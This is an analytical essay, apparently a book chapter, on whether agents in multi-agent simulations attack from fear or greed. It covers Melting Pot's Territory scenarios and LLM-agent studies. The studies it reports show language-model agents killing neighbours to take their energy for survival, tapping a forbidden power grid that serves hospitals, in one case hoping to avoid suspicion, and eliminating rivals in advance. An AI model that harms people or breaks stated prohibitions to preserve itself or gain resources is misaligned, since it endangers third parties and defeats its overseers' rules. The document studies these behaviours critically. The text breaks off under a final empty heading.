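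This calculation overestimates the agents, however. A trained network uses a clue only if doing so increased its reward in training, and an agent whose training partners were always active had no reason to learn what it means when a player stands still. If its partners also fired at every opportunity, it may have learned to fire at any player within range. Next to an idle bot, it will probably keep firing out of habit, like a Gathering agent whose rival loses its beam after training. An agent that learned to clear away competitors will probably keep firing too.

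The test is more informative when an agent does not attack. An agent that zaps aggressors but ignores idle bots is responding to something about its neighbour, most likely the threat. However, the idle bot in Rooms stands in a separate room, so an agent that never leaves its own room may never have had a chance to zap it.

The designers anticipated part of this problem. They test agents both as a majority alongside one idle bot and as a lone visitor among idle bots. If the group does well but the lone visitor does badly, they conclude that the group probably never responded to the opportunity. They assume the visitor didn't expand because it didn't notice the opportunity, and don't consider that it might have noticed and been content with what it had.

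In Rooms, the scenario with one idle bot also tests whether a group stays peaceful when there is land to spare. If the other eight players divide the idle bot's land equally, each gets 12.5% more. If one agent takes all of it and sets off a chain of invasions, researchers could detect the fighting from a fall in the group's average reward, but they couldn't tell from that whether the later invaders attacked out of greed or alarm.

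### Better targets for a predator

The tolerant neighbours, which appear only in Inside Out, seem to me the more useful opponents. They own walls worth taking and seldom start fights, so attacking one offers a possible gain and serves little defensive purpose. As with the idle bot, an agent may still attack because it wrongly expects trouble, but the neighbours at least give a predator a reason to attack.

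Comparing an agent's behaviour across opponents would reveal more about why it attacks than any one scenario. An agent that attacks out of fear should fire most at bots that invade. A predatory agent should prefer victims that are rich and unlikely to shoot back, so it would attack tolerant neighbours and avoid aggressors unless they were already weakened. An agent that fires equally at everyone could be either, or could just be firing out of habit.

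The exploiters would make this comparison cleaner. An exploiter trained among tolerant neighbours has had a billion steps to learn that they rarely attack first. If it still attacks them, gain explains the attacks better than fear does. An exploiter trained among idle bots should learn to ignore them, since zapping them earns nothing. The designers have already trained exploiters for the individual test scenarios, so someone would only have to record their shots.

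Melting Pot's substrates emit an event whenever one player zaps another, and events can depend on which players were involved and where the zap happened. The designers used these events as reward signals when they built the bots.

### What the baseline agents scored

The 2021 paper gives average rewards for agents that met painters in Open and aggressors in Rooms. As before, "own" and "group" indicate whose reward each agent trained on.

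| Agent | Open, eight agents with one painter | Open, one agent among eight painters | Rooms, eight agents with one aggressor | Rooms, one agent among eight aggressors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, own | 53.1 | 60.4 | 186.4 | 27.3 |
| A3C, group | 7.3 | 7.1 | 160.4 | 12.9 |
| OPRE, own | 44.3 | 58.2 | 158.0 | 6.2 |
| OPRE, group | 21.1 | 19.3 | 70.6 | 15.3 |
| V-MPO, own | 40.5 | 94.2 | 128.0 | 5.7 |
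| V-MPO, group | 17.1 | 39.0 | 161.5 | 4.3 |
| Exploiter | 45.1 | 60.5 | 203.8 | 273.4 |
| Random | 4.7 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 1.8 |

One aggressor did moderate damage in Rooms. The selfish A3C agents each earned 236.3 in training and 186.4 with the aggressor present, a loss of about 400 points across eight agents, or the training income of 1.7 agents. The designers had predicted that agents that had forgotten how to defend themselves would suffer more. The A3C agents that shared reward lost 20% of their training income and the selfish ones 21%, even though agents that share reward have less reason to fight in training and so might be expected to forget more. Perhaps both kinds could defend themselves, or neither could and the aggressor ran out of time.

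When a single trained agent was placed among eight aggressors, even the best one earned only 27.3, a tenth of the exploiter's 273.4. The exploiter also earned more than the A3C agents did among themselves. Melting Pot explains that this is possible because aggressors fight one another, so a visitor often does best by waiting for a battle and then claiming the losers' walls. This strategy is opportunistic, but it need not involve attacking anyone. The exploiter could have earned its score by defending itself and waiting to claim walls, or by killing many players.

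Newcomers did worse in Inside Out, where, according to *Melting Pot 2.0*, even the exploiter did no better than a random agent when it was alone among four aggressors.

The selfish V-MPO agents are the hardest to understand. In training on Rooms they earned only 54.4 each, which looked like the result of fighting. Yet eight of them earned 128.0 each when an aggressor took the ninth place, so the low training rewards can't be explained by the agents never having learned to paint. But if fighting among themselves had lowered their rewards, they shouldn't have done better with an aggressor in the group, and the rewards don't explain why they did.

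V-MPO's results as a visitor are consistent with opportunism. Its agent earned 94.2 among painters that rarely fire, more than the exploiter did and well above its own 62.6 in training, but almost nothing among aggressors. The designers had suggested that a visitor among painters would do best by holding an area and zapping whoever came close. The V-MPO agent may have done this, or it may have painted quickly and been lucky that nobody shot at it.

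Another test, called universalization, fills every player's place with copies of a single trained agent. The designers expect overly aggressive agents to do very badly in it. In Rooms, copies of the selfish V-MPO agents earned 56.0, against 230.2 for the selfish A3C agents, so by the designers' interpretation V-MPO learned to be too aggressive. But the test can't show whether an agent attacks out of greed or fear, because copies of either kind would destroy one another.

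*Melting Pot 2.0* plots the rewards for the newer scenarios, including those with idle bots, as learning curves. It reports that in Rooms, a random agent visiting idle bots scored higher than some of the trained agents, though lower than most. Those trained agents can't have been attacked, since all their neighbours were idle. They must have failed to claim or keep walls for some other reason, perhaps because a motionless world was so unlike their training. A low score among idle bots is therefore not a sign of restraint.

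### Why the official score hides the motive

Suppose three agents each visit eight idle bots in Rooms. The numbers are illustrative. Each room has 24 walls, which together yield about as much reward over a 1,000-step episode as the A3C agents earned in training. The first agent paints its own room at once and stays there. The second paints all nine rooms at a steady pace over the first 400 steps and never zaps a bot. The third spends 100 steps zapping the bots, then paints all nine rooms at the same pace as the second. I ignore any walls the agents break.

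| Visitor | Points | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in its own room | 234 | 0.13 |
| Paints everything, zaps no bots | 1,674 | 1.00 |
| Zaps all the bots, then paints everything | 1,458 | 0.87 |

(The rescaling takes 1,674 as the best result and 10 points as the random agent's.)

An agent's score depends on how much land it takes. The third agent loses a little for wasted time and nothing for removing eight harmless players, while the agent that left its neighbours' rooms alone comes last by a wide margin. The designers intended this, because the scenario tests whether an agent understands where reward comes from, and they describe claiming everything as rational when the competitors are gone. The score therefore measures competence reasonably well but motive poorly.

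In resident mode, the focal average hides conquests among the focal agents, as the training averages did. A group could pass the idle-bot test with a high average even if one member had eliminated several others.

The designers propose a second measure, the average reward of the bots, to catch harm that focal agents do to outsiders. It would help with tolerant neighbours, whose income falls when somebody takes their walls, but not with idle bots, which earn nothing whether or not anyone zaps them. They also suggest measuring how equally the bots' rewards are spread, but the formula divides by the bots' total reward, which is zero if they are all idle.

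On average over the substrates examined, the bots earned more alongside agents trained on group reward than alongside selfish ones. This difference is a side effect of training, but it doesn't show that the selfish agents were predators, since defensive fire also reduces the bots' reward.

### The 2023 contest

Trivedi and colleagues list "Resisting Temptation" among the behaviours they hoped Rooms would elicit in the Melting Pot contest. They ranked entrants by focal per-capita return, the same measure as before. If a hidden scenario contained only idle neighbours, as one of the published Rooms scenarios does, resisting temptation there would have lowered an entrant's score.

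The final round had 51 hidden scenarios across the four worlds, using either the original bots or bots built by the same methods. Of the 23 teams in that round, eight beat the best baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0*. Because the ranking averages over all four worlds, a team's place is weak evidence of how its agents behaved in Rooms, and weaker evidence of why they fired. Some of the successful entries used hand-written rules instead of learning. For those, asking whether an attack came from fear or greed means asking what the programmer intended.

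A re-analysis of the contest supports the suspicion that high scores and cooperative ability are different things. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used seven of the organizers' labels for the social abilities each scenario demands, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions. For each entry, they estimated an ability for each of the seven demands and a "base chance", which describes how well the entry does when a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven factors, one per demand. Each factor is the matching ability if the scenario has that demand, and the base chance if it doesn't.

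In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the expected score is the base chance to the seventh power. A base chance of 0.95 gives about 0.70, and 0.90 gives about 0.48, so small differences in base chance can change the score a lot.

Tešić and colleagues found that higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and following conventions. They think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their edge in scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage. The winner's use of a hard-coded policy tailored to each world is consistent with this explanation.

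An agent that seized everything from passive neighbours would presumably raise its base chance, if the organizers had attached no cooperative demand to that scenario. An agent that simply painted faster would too, and Tešić and colleagues mention general competence as an explanation. They didn't model differences between the four worlds, and none of their seven abilities covers self-defence.

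## Do language-model agents attack over scarce resources, and do their stated reasons show why?

Some language-model agents attack over scarce resources. Unlike the agents in Gathering and Melting Pot, they write out their reasoning before they act, so they can give explanations for their attacks. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put such agents in a world where killing a neighbour is a quick way to get energy. In their harshest test, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and the explanations they quote are about needing energy to survive.

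### A world where killing also robs

Masumori and Ikegami based their world on Sugarscape, Epstein and Axtell's 1996 simulation of agents with simple rules competing for resources. On a 30 by 30 grid, an agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay still, gains 50 by stepping onto an energy source, and dies when its energy runs out. With 150 units it can produce offspring. It can also give energy to or attack a nearby agent. According to the instructions, an attack kills the other agent and gives its energy to the attacker. The instructions list no penalty for attacking, and an attack doesn't use up the agent's move, because the reply form has separate lines for moving, sharing and attacking.

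The instructions never tell the agents to survive, so Masumori and Ikegami treat attempts to survive as something the models picked up in training, from human writing full of survival reasoning. But the instructions aren't neutral, because they mention dying and killing. They also ask the agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings" at every step, which makes it natural to write as a creature that could die.

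### Two agents and no food

In the harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other, each with 20 units of energy, and put no food on the grid. They tested eight models with the standard instructions and again with one added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game."

The paper reports percentages without the number of trials, but there were almost certainly six. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. The paper also gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of energy gifts per trial. If all the gifts happened in one trial out of n, the standard deviation divided by the mean is √n. For GPT-4o with the game sentence, this ratio is 1.22 ÷ 0.5 = 2.44, and √6 is 2.45. The 83.3% would then be five trials out of six.

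The table converts the percentages to trials out of six. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which agents had orders to fetch treasure from across a poison zone and knew that entering it would soon kill them.

| Model | Attacked, standard | Attacked, "game" | Shared, standard | Shared, "game" | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
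| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Five of the eight models never attacked in a combined 60 trials, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. However, each cell had only six trials, so the estimates are imprecise. Five attacks in six trials are compatible with a true rate from 36% to nearly 100%, and no attacks in six with a rate of up to 46%. All eight models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer models from the same developers may behave differently.

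The table doesn't support Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacked as often as Pro under the standard instructions.

The poison experiment also makes it harder to attribute the attacks to a general survival instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its neighbour in half the trials but walked into the poison every time it was ordered to. GPT-4.1-mini usually refused to enter the poison but never attacked. Both models could still have a survival instinct if obedience outweighs it in Gemini and reluctance to kill outweighs it in GPT-4.1-mini, but then knowing that a model has the instinct would do little to predict its behaviour.

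### What an attack is worth when there is no food

Suppose both agents stand still, so each unit of energy lasts one step. If neither attacks, each lives 20 steps. If only one attacks, it kills the other at once and lives 40 steps. If both attack and the simulator handles the attacks one at a time in random order, each agent has an even chance of living 40 steps or none. In the notation of the matrix games, R = 20, T = 40, S = 0 and P = 20 on average.

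Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both 20. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains by attacking whatever it expects the other to do, so its expectations can't be inferred from its choice. The test doesn't meet Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, because R and P are equal. A killing transfers energy without wasting any, so the pair has 40 steps of life to divide whether or not one kills the other.

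Living longer helps an agent only if it might find food. No food could appear, but the agents had reason to expect some, because their standard instructions state that there are energy sources on the grid. Masumori and Ikegami kept those instructions the same across experiments. An agent can walk ten squares in search of food with 20 units of energy and twenty squares with 40. In many trials the two agents searched together until both died.

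When an agent attacks would be better evidence of its motive than whether it attacks. The energy it could gain by killing its neighbour falls at every step, so an agent that only wants to live longer should kill immediately. If it waits until both have five units left, it lives 25 steps in total instead of 40. An agent that expects an attack should also strike immediately. An agent that holds out until it is nearly dead behaves as though it is reluctant to kill, apart from any effect on its own survival. One attacker that Masumori and Ikegami quote had messaged its neighbour and received no answer before attacking. They report whether each trial included an attack, but not at which step.

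They describe the attacks as self-preservation. That term covers both an agent that kills because it expects to be killed and one that robs a harmless neighbour to stay alive. The second case is opportunistic predation, even if the robber is starving.

### One sentence about a game

Adding the sentence about a game cut GPT-4o's attacks from five of six trials to one. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from three to none, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at three. One sentence in the paper's text reverses the Flash result. Across all eight models, trials with an attack fell from 11 of 48 to 4, and trials with sharing rose from 6 to 11.

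The evidence for GPT-4o alone is weaker than it looks. If the sentence had no effect and six of the 12 trials would have included an attack anyway, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. GPT-4o is also the most striking of eight cases, which makes its result the most likely to be partly due to luck.

If the effect is real, it has several possible explanations. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect genuine survival instincts, because they mostly stopped once the model took the situation to be a game. But the standard instructions read like the opening of a survival story, and the model may have attacked because desperate characters in such stories often kill. The word "game" may also have reduced attacks by bringing to mind rules and fair play. The opposite result would have been plausible too, since people generally consider killing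 an opponent in a game less serious than killing someone in life.

Whichever explanation is right, the sentence changed none of the payoffs. It could have changed what GPT-4o expected its neighbour to do, but by the arithmetic above, an agent that wants to live longer should attack regardless of what it expects. So the attacks depended at least partly on how the model interpreted its situation. Similarly, a description of a beam was probably enough to make the models that wrote programs for Gathering include combat rules.

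In preliminary experiments, Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" and found similar tendencies, though they give no rates. This suggests that the results don't depend on the word "kill", but the rest of the instructions could still have influenced them.

### Longer runs with food

Masumori and Ikegami also ran groups of up to 60 agents for 1,000 steps in a world with food. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked. GPT-4o agents shared energy often and attacked occasionally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents tended to attack less when they shared more. GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce and rarely shared.

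GPT-4o seems to have attacked more when food was short, as the Gathering agents did. But the long runs differed from the two-agent test in more than food, since their agents had many neighbours and could reproduce. Violence was also measured differently. A two-agent trial counts as violent if either agent attacks even once in a lifetime of at most 20 steps, whereas attacks in the long runs, which had dozens of agents and lasted hundreds of steps, are described only as happening "occasionally", with no rate given.

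Killing also brings a different reward here than in Gathering, because the killer takes the victim's stored energy, and victims store more when food is plentiful. Masumori and Ikegami show the record of an agent with 343 units, nearly as much as seven energy sources provide and enough for two offspring. An agent that wanted as much energy as possible would have more reason to attack when food was plentiful than when it was scarce, but the models behaved as though energy mattered mostly when they were about to run out.

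With ten energy sources and four other agents in view, the same agent attacked nobody and described the others as "non-threatening". This suggests that the models can take threat into account, but there is no evidence that this judgment is why the agent did not attack.

### Harming people who can't strike back

Making the victim harmless is a cleaner way to remove fear of the victim. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) does this in a simulation where agents can't attack one another but can harm people outside their group. Four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns. Each loses one unit of power a turn and needs 12.5 units in all. An agent can draw up to five units a turn from a shared battery, or take ten units from a power grid. The instructions warn that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and forbid using it because doing so directly harms people. Unlike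 the Sugarscape agents, these agents are explicitly told to survive.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested eleven models at three levels of scarcity, with ten runs for each combination. The shared battery and each agent start with the same amount of power. For six of the models, the table gives the average number of times per run that the four agents tapped the grid.

| Model | 30 units each | 15 units each | 10 units each | Agents surviving at 10 units |
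|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled) | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

Scarcity increased the harm done by some models, and Mohammadi and Yavari found a statistically significant change in five of the eleven models. The choice of model mattered more than scarcity. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents tapped the grid once in ten runs at the scarcest level, even though more than half of them died.

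The people on the grid can't do anything to the agents, so fear of them can't explain the taps. The need to survive explains only a few taps. At the scarcest level, each agent starts 2.5 units short, so one tap each, or four per run, would save the group even if nobody used the battery. Gemini 2.0 Flash agents made 36. At the other two levels, every agent starts with more power than it needs, so no taps were necessary for survival.

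Greed and fear, in the sense used so far, don't explain most of these taps. The instructions may be one cause, since they give the goal as surviving "by maintaining your personal power". A model that took this to mean that more power is always better would have had something to gain from every tap. Another possible cause is bad arithmetic, which the agents' own explanations seem to show.

### An attack on a fellow selfish agent

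In both studies so far, an agent could gain something by doing harm. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also lets agents hurt one another without any immediate gain. Eight agents live as hunter-gatherers, eating plants and hunting animals to restore their health points. They can also rob another agent, which takes health from the victim for the robber, or fight, which only reduces the victim's health. Each agent's instructions give it a moral type. Two agents care about everyone, two about those who return the favour, two about their kin, and two only about themselves.

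Under the rules, agents of equal strength succeed 60% of the time when they rob or fight, and either action uses one point. A successful robbery takes three points, so robbing gains 0.8 points on average. A successful fight does six points of damage but gains nothing. An agent that wants food should therefore rob, since fighting uses a point only to weaken another agent.

Most of the experiments ran on GPT-5-mini, a newer model than those in the Sugarscape study. In four runs, Zhou and colleagues halved the supply of plants and animals. They describe killings in these runs as rare, but report one case in detail. At the second step, a selfish agent attacked the other selfish agent, which had done nothing to it, and cut its health from 20 to 14. The attacker had reasoned that the other agent would compete with it to reproduce and had to be eliminated first, being "same type, most dangerous".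 It kept attacking from step 4 to step 9. The victim never fought back, and spent its turns trying to arrange joint hunts with agents that ignored it.

The attacker chose to fight instead of rob, which rules out hunger as the immediate reason. It may have feared the other agent or wanted to remove a competitor for food, and "dangerous" could mean either. Every agent could see the others' moral types, and the attacker's own instructions described it as willing to steal or fight if necessary, so it had good reason to expect the same from an agent of its own type. But it kept attacking for several steps after the first blow brought no retaliation, which is easier to explain if it wanted to remove a competitor.

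The reason it gave also refers to a contest that barely exists under the rules, since an agent can reproduce without a mate once it is old and healthy enough. The two selfish agents did share a food supply, though, and were instructed that their success would be measured by how common their family was at the end, which a model might interpret as a competition.

Meanwhile, a reciprocal agent had announced at the first step that both selfish agents were threats and proposed eliminating them once its allies had built up their health. One of those allies, an agent that cared only about its kin, killed the weakened victim at step 10. At step 15 the reciprocal agent and this ally killed the attacker as well. The coalition described its plan as protection, but it chose its targets by their labels before either had acted. According to Zhou and colleagues, its first victim had not attacked anyone.

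The selfish agent's instructions didn't tell it to be hostile to its own type, but they encouraged conflict more than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they call that hostility "entirely emergent". Agents had to keep a memory file that classed each of the others as family, ally, enemy or something similar, with fields for planning retaliation after an unfair hunt. They also had to check that their reasoning was faithful to their moral type before acting.

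### What stated reasons are worth as evidence

In all three simulations, an agent writes its reasoning before it names its action. A language model generates new text based on what it has already written, so the reasoning can affect the action. Zhou and colleagues have some evidence that it does. When they asked GPT-5 to guess each agent's moral type from its behaviour, its accuracy was 0.89. Accuracy fell to 0.82 when they removed the agents' planning step and to 0.78 when they removed the memory file. Writing plans down and keeping records made the agents behave more like the types they were playing.

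Agents also sometimes gave unflattering reasons, which are hard to dismiss as excuses. In a run with plentiful power, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent with 29 units decided on the first turn to go to the grid. It wrote that it could tap the grid once without arousing much suspicion, and that it wanted an early advantage. Because power was plentiful, greed explains this decision better than need does.

Deception is probably a smaller problem here than between states. The Sugarscape agents wrote private thoughts as well as messages to each other, and the thoughts matched the messages in the cases Masumori and Ikegami quote. One agent thought attacking might be the only way to survive, and told its neighbour, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

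But an honest explanation can still be wrong. Another Gemini 2.0 Flash agent wrote on its second turn that it had 13 units and needed more power to survive the next 11 turns, although it used one unit a turn and already had enough. Three turns later, with nine turns to go, it described 16 units as "dangerously low". It can't have needed the taps that followed to survive. The agent may have miscalculated, or it may have produced the explanation that its survival instructions made most likely, and we can't tell which from the printed reasoning.

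Other explanations conflict with the rules of the simulation. A Sugarscape agent wrote that its neighbour had already attacked it, but under the instructions an attack kills, so either attacks sometimes failed or the agent was mistaken. It then gave low energy as its reason for attacking, so its account contains both a defensive and a predatory reason. An investigator who had to pick one would probably pick the one that fitted their own theory.

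Agents' explanations also repeat ideas from their instructions. In one version of Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, an agent that taps the grid is then told in its observations that it feels a strong sense of guilt. Agents wrote about their "immense guilt", invited the others to talk and tried to give power away. The guilt plainly came from the inserted text, but the behaviour changed too. In the scarcest setting, Gemini 2.0 Flash agents went from 36 taps a run to about eight. So a reason can come straight from the prompt and still affect what the agent does. This weakens the claim that the models have an instinct of their own more than the claim that they act on the reasons they state.

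Agents' later behaviour only sometimes matched their stated intentions. In another version, the instructions told agents in advance that tapping the grid would make them feel guilty. Some then wrote that they would tap now and help the others later. At the scarcest level, Gemini 2.0 Flash agents tapped the grid 8.5 times a run and gave power to one another 5.5 times, so they did a fair amount of the helping they had promised. Qwen 2.5 72B agents tapped it 20.8 times and gave power away 1.9 times.

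It is more useful to treat an agent's stated reason as a prediction of its behavior than as an account of its motives. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents wrote that they wouldn't use the grid because it would harm people. If that reason held, they would refuse even when close to death, and they nearly always did. One with half a unit of power left on the final turn turned to the empty battery instead. But an agent can also have a low count of grid use for reasons other than principle. An agent running on Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, which Mohammadi and Yavari also class as ethical, tried to tap the grid when its power was critically low and failed because it was in the wrong room.

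None of the three papers counts how often each kind of reason came before an attack. They quote a handful of passages from thousands of decisions, and researchers naturally choose vivid ones. The Sugarscape agent that attacked after its neighbour failed to answer gave that silence as part of its reason. If the reason was genuine, agents like it should attack less often when the neighbour replies. Masumori and Ikegami recorded every message, so their logs could be used to check this.

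## Which features of a world make defence and predation look alike?

Investigators have to infer a Gathering agent's motive for shooting from the rules of the world and a record of its actions. Several common rules make this difficult. Some raise greed and fear together, so either could explain a rise in attacks. Others add shots that neither motive explains, or hide information an agent would need to defend itself against the right rival.

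### One beam for every purpose

In Gathering, the commons game and Territory, agents can stop a rival only with the beam, since they can't shield themselves, push anyone back or give a warning. An agent that wants only to be left alone can walk away or fire, and if it fires accurately it ends up alone with the apples, just as a predator would. The reward an attacker gains is therefore poor evidence of a predatory motive.

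The beam can also serve purposes that are neither defensive nor predatory. In Allelopathic Harvest, a Melting Pot game, players grow red, green and blue berries, and a colour ripens faster when more plants share it, so the group does best by settling on one colour. According to *Melting Pot 2.0*, players can use the beam to punish one another or to compete over berries, so a player may be zapped only for planting the wrong colour. In the suite's "in the Matrix" games, one player zaps another to play a round of a matrix game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player that never zaps plays only when others zap it, and a high zap count shows only that a player starts many rounds.

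Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, compare punishment by beam to honking a car horn. Drivers honk to admonish one another and also to warn of danger, and other drivers can usually tell which from the context, but someone who only counted honks could not. Researchers who count every use of the beam as aggression include punishment and self-defence, which makes a world look more predatory than it is.

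### Scarcity and removal time move both motives

Scarcity increases what an agent can gain by attacking its rival and what the rival can gain by attacking it, which makes the rival more dangerous. In the illustrative payoffs for Gathering, lowering the supply from 0.4 to 0.3 apples a step raised the greed motive from −3.2 to 0.1 apples and the fear motive from 1.8 to 2.6.

Suppose the food supply falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If the rival stays mostly peaceful and fights in one match out of ten, an agent's expected gain from attacking rises from −2.7 apples to 0.35, which is only a slight incentive. If the rival has learned under the same shortage to fight in nine matches out of ten, the gain is 2.35 apples. Most of that gain comes from the change in the rival's behaviour, although the experimenter changed only the food supply. People who see attacks increase as food runs short will tend to attribute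 them to the shortage itself, and so overestimate greed.

Removal time has a similar double effect, but only when food is scarce. The table shows the two motives over the time that two fighters need to remove each other once. It uses the same illustrative assumptions as before, and N is the removal time in steps.

| Supply per step | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2N − 1.6 | 0.2N − 1.6 |
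| 0.3 | 0.1N − 2.4 | 0.2N − 2.4 |
| 0.4 | −3.2 | 0.2N − 3.2 |

At a supply of 0.2, lengthening the removal time from 25 to 100 steps raises both fear and greed from 3.4 apples to 18.4. The two are equal at every removal time, so varying it cannot separate them. At a supply of 0.4, longer removals increase fear and leave greed negative. Removal time is therefore a worse guide to motive when apples are scarce, which is also when agents fight most.

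The term "conflict cost", which Leibo and colleagues use for the removal time, can bias readers towards seeing defence. It makes agents that fire more when removals are long sound cautious, even where the gain from removing a rival has grown as much as the risk of being removed.

### Attacks that bring a second benefit

In the language-model Sugarscape, killing an agent also takes its energy, so an agent that kills in self-defence can't avoid robbing its attacker. In the earlier example of two agents without food, the greed and fear motives were both 20 steps of life. If killing transferred no energy, an attacker would live 20 steps whether or not it killed a peaceful neighbour, so greed would be zero. Fear would be 10, because fighting back would give an agent an even chance of living 20 steps instead of no chance. The energy transfer therefore accounts for all of the greed and half of the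 fear in that example.

Masumori and Ikegami also tell agents in the instructions that they can kill others "to get their energy", so an agent that mentions energy when it explains an attack may be repeating the purpose it was given. Each agent's status report lists who has attacked it, which suggests that some targets survive, even though the instructions refer to killing. An investigator could use this list to check whether an agent's claim to be retaliating was true.

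Territory separates the two benefits a little, because an attacker still has to paint the walls that a removed player leaves behind. A recording shows whether the attacker painted them, but a defender that had removed an invader would also have good reason to paint the walls.

In the commons game, the second benefit is regrowth. Removing any harvester, threatening or not, helps food regrow for the agents still in play. This raises the greed motive as defined so far, because the attacker gains by zapping a peaceful agent. But it is awkward to call the attack predation when it also saves the food supply for the group.

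*Melting Pot 2.0* recommends such shots in one test on the open version of its commons world, Commons Harvest. The test adds two pacifist bots to five focal agents. The bots never zap anyone but eat patches of apples bare. The paper advises the focal agents to harvest sustainably and to zap the bots whenever they come too close to a patch. A record of the zaps would show the focal agents repeatedly attacking neighbours that never shoot back, while the harm the bots do would appear only in the record of apples.

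### Crowds and accidents

Agents in a crowded world zap one another more even if their motives stay the same. In the commons game, each agent fires by accident about once every 80 steps, and its beam covers up to 100 squares. If the agents spread out evenly over a map of 2,000 squares and no beams run off the edge, six agents would hit one another by accident about 19 times in a 1,000-step episode. Twelve agents would do so about 80 times, because there are twice as many shooters and each shot has about twice as many possible targets. In the twelve-agent game, accidents alone would lower the peace score from 12 to about 10.

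Accidents caused by random actions raise every measured level of conflict above what the agents' motives alone would produce. They don't explain why the agents trained by Perolat and colleagues became less peaceful late in training, because the share of random actions never rises during training.

A shortage of food can also crowd agents together, because they converge on whatever apples are left. An agent that fires at one in five of the rivals it meets will fire more often when it meets more of them, which looks like escalation even though the rule it follows hasn't changed.

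Accidental attacks can teach agents to attack deliberately. Vinitsky and colleagues gave each agent a classifier, a second neural network that learned which behaviour the group punished from a public record of zaps. Agents received extra reward for zapping in line with the classifier's predictions. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the group's income rose early and then fell. One explanation that Vinitsky and colleagues suggest is that random shots kept hitting cooperative agents, so the classifiers learned to predict that cooperators should be punished. Agents would then be rewarded for attacking cooperators on purpose.

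### Peaceful or just bad at fighting

Bigger networks attacked more in Gathering, probably because aiming is hard to learn, so a low attack rate may reflect poor skill. Skill and incentive are also hard to separate in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), which describes a population that evolves by selection in a 256-by-256-square world called Ocean. At full strength, an attack instantly kills any agent within its radius. Halving the damage considerably reduced both attacks per agent and kills per attack, while the population grew. Halving it again had a smaller effect.

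According to the paper, weaker attacks are less useful, so selection favours them less, and agents forage more and never become skilled attackers. However, killings per attack would fall by about half even if skill stayed the same, because a killing would usually take two hits instead of one. A much larger drop would suggest worse aim, or targets that escape after the first hit. Weaker attacks are also less useful for defence, so the fall in attacks doesn't show whether agents had less to gain from predation or less to fear from other agents.

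Poor aim also changes who gets hit. A rival that stands still while it waits for an apple is easier to hit than one that charges. An agent that fires in defence but aims poorly might therefore hit mostly gatherers, and look like a predator if judged by its victims. Counting shots instead of hits avoids this error but overstates the aggression of agents that miss a lot.

### Agents that can't tell who fired

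A Gathering agent can't see behind itself, so it may not see who zapped it. This matters little in a game with two players, because only the rival can have fired. In the commons game, any of eleven other agents could have fired. Each agent sees itself as blue and all the others as red, so it couldn't recognise the one that zapped it even if it had seen the shot.

Suppose only one of the eleven rivals ever fires. An agent that learns from being zapped to treat red shapes as dangerous will treat all eleven the same way. If it then fires out of fear at whichever rival comes near, about ten in eleven of its targets will be agents that have never zapped anyone. Its shots will look unprovoked, so defence looks like predation when agents have a narrow view and their rivals look identical.

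Each player in Territory has its own colour, so players can retaliate against the right attacker, but they can't see most of the map. Attackers are easiest to identify in the language-model Sugarscape, where agents are numbered and the status report lists their attackers.

### Habits from earlier company

The agents a learner meets in training can affect its behaviour long after they are gone. Two sets of bots in Commons Harvest show how large this effect can be. The pacifist bots received a penalty for every zap during training. The aggressive bots, like the aggressors in Territory, trained beside agents rewarded for zapping and became quick to zap anyone nearby. Both sets seek apples, and the test includes neither the penalty nor the violent companions.

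Habits learned among violent companions can therefore look like predation. Training among pacifists can also mislead, because an agent that has never faced an attack may leave its neighbours alone in a test and yet be unable to defend itself when it needs to. So a test can make the first agent look greedier than it is and the second more restrained, and a recording of the test doesn't show the training histories that explain the difference.

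### Two agents with the same zap rate

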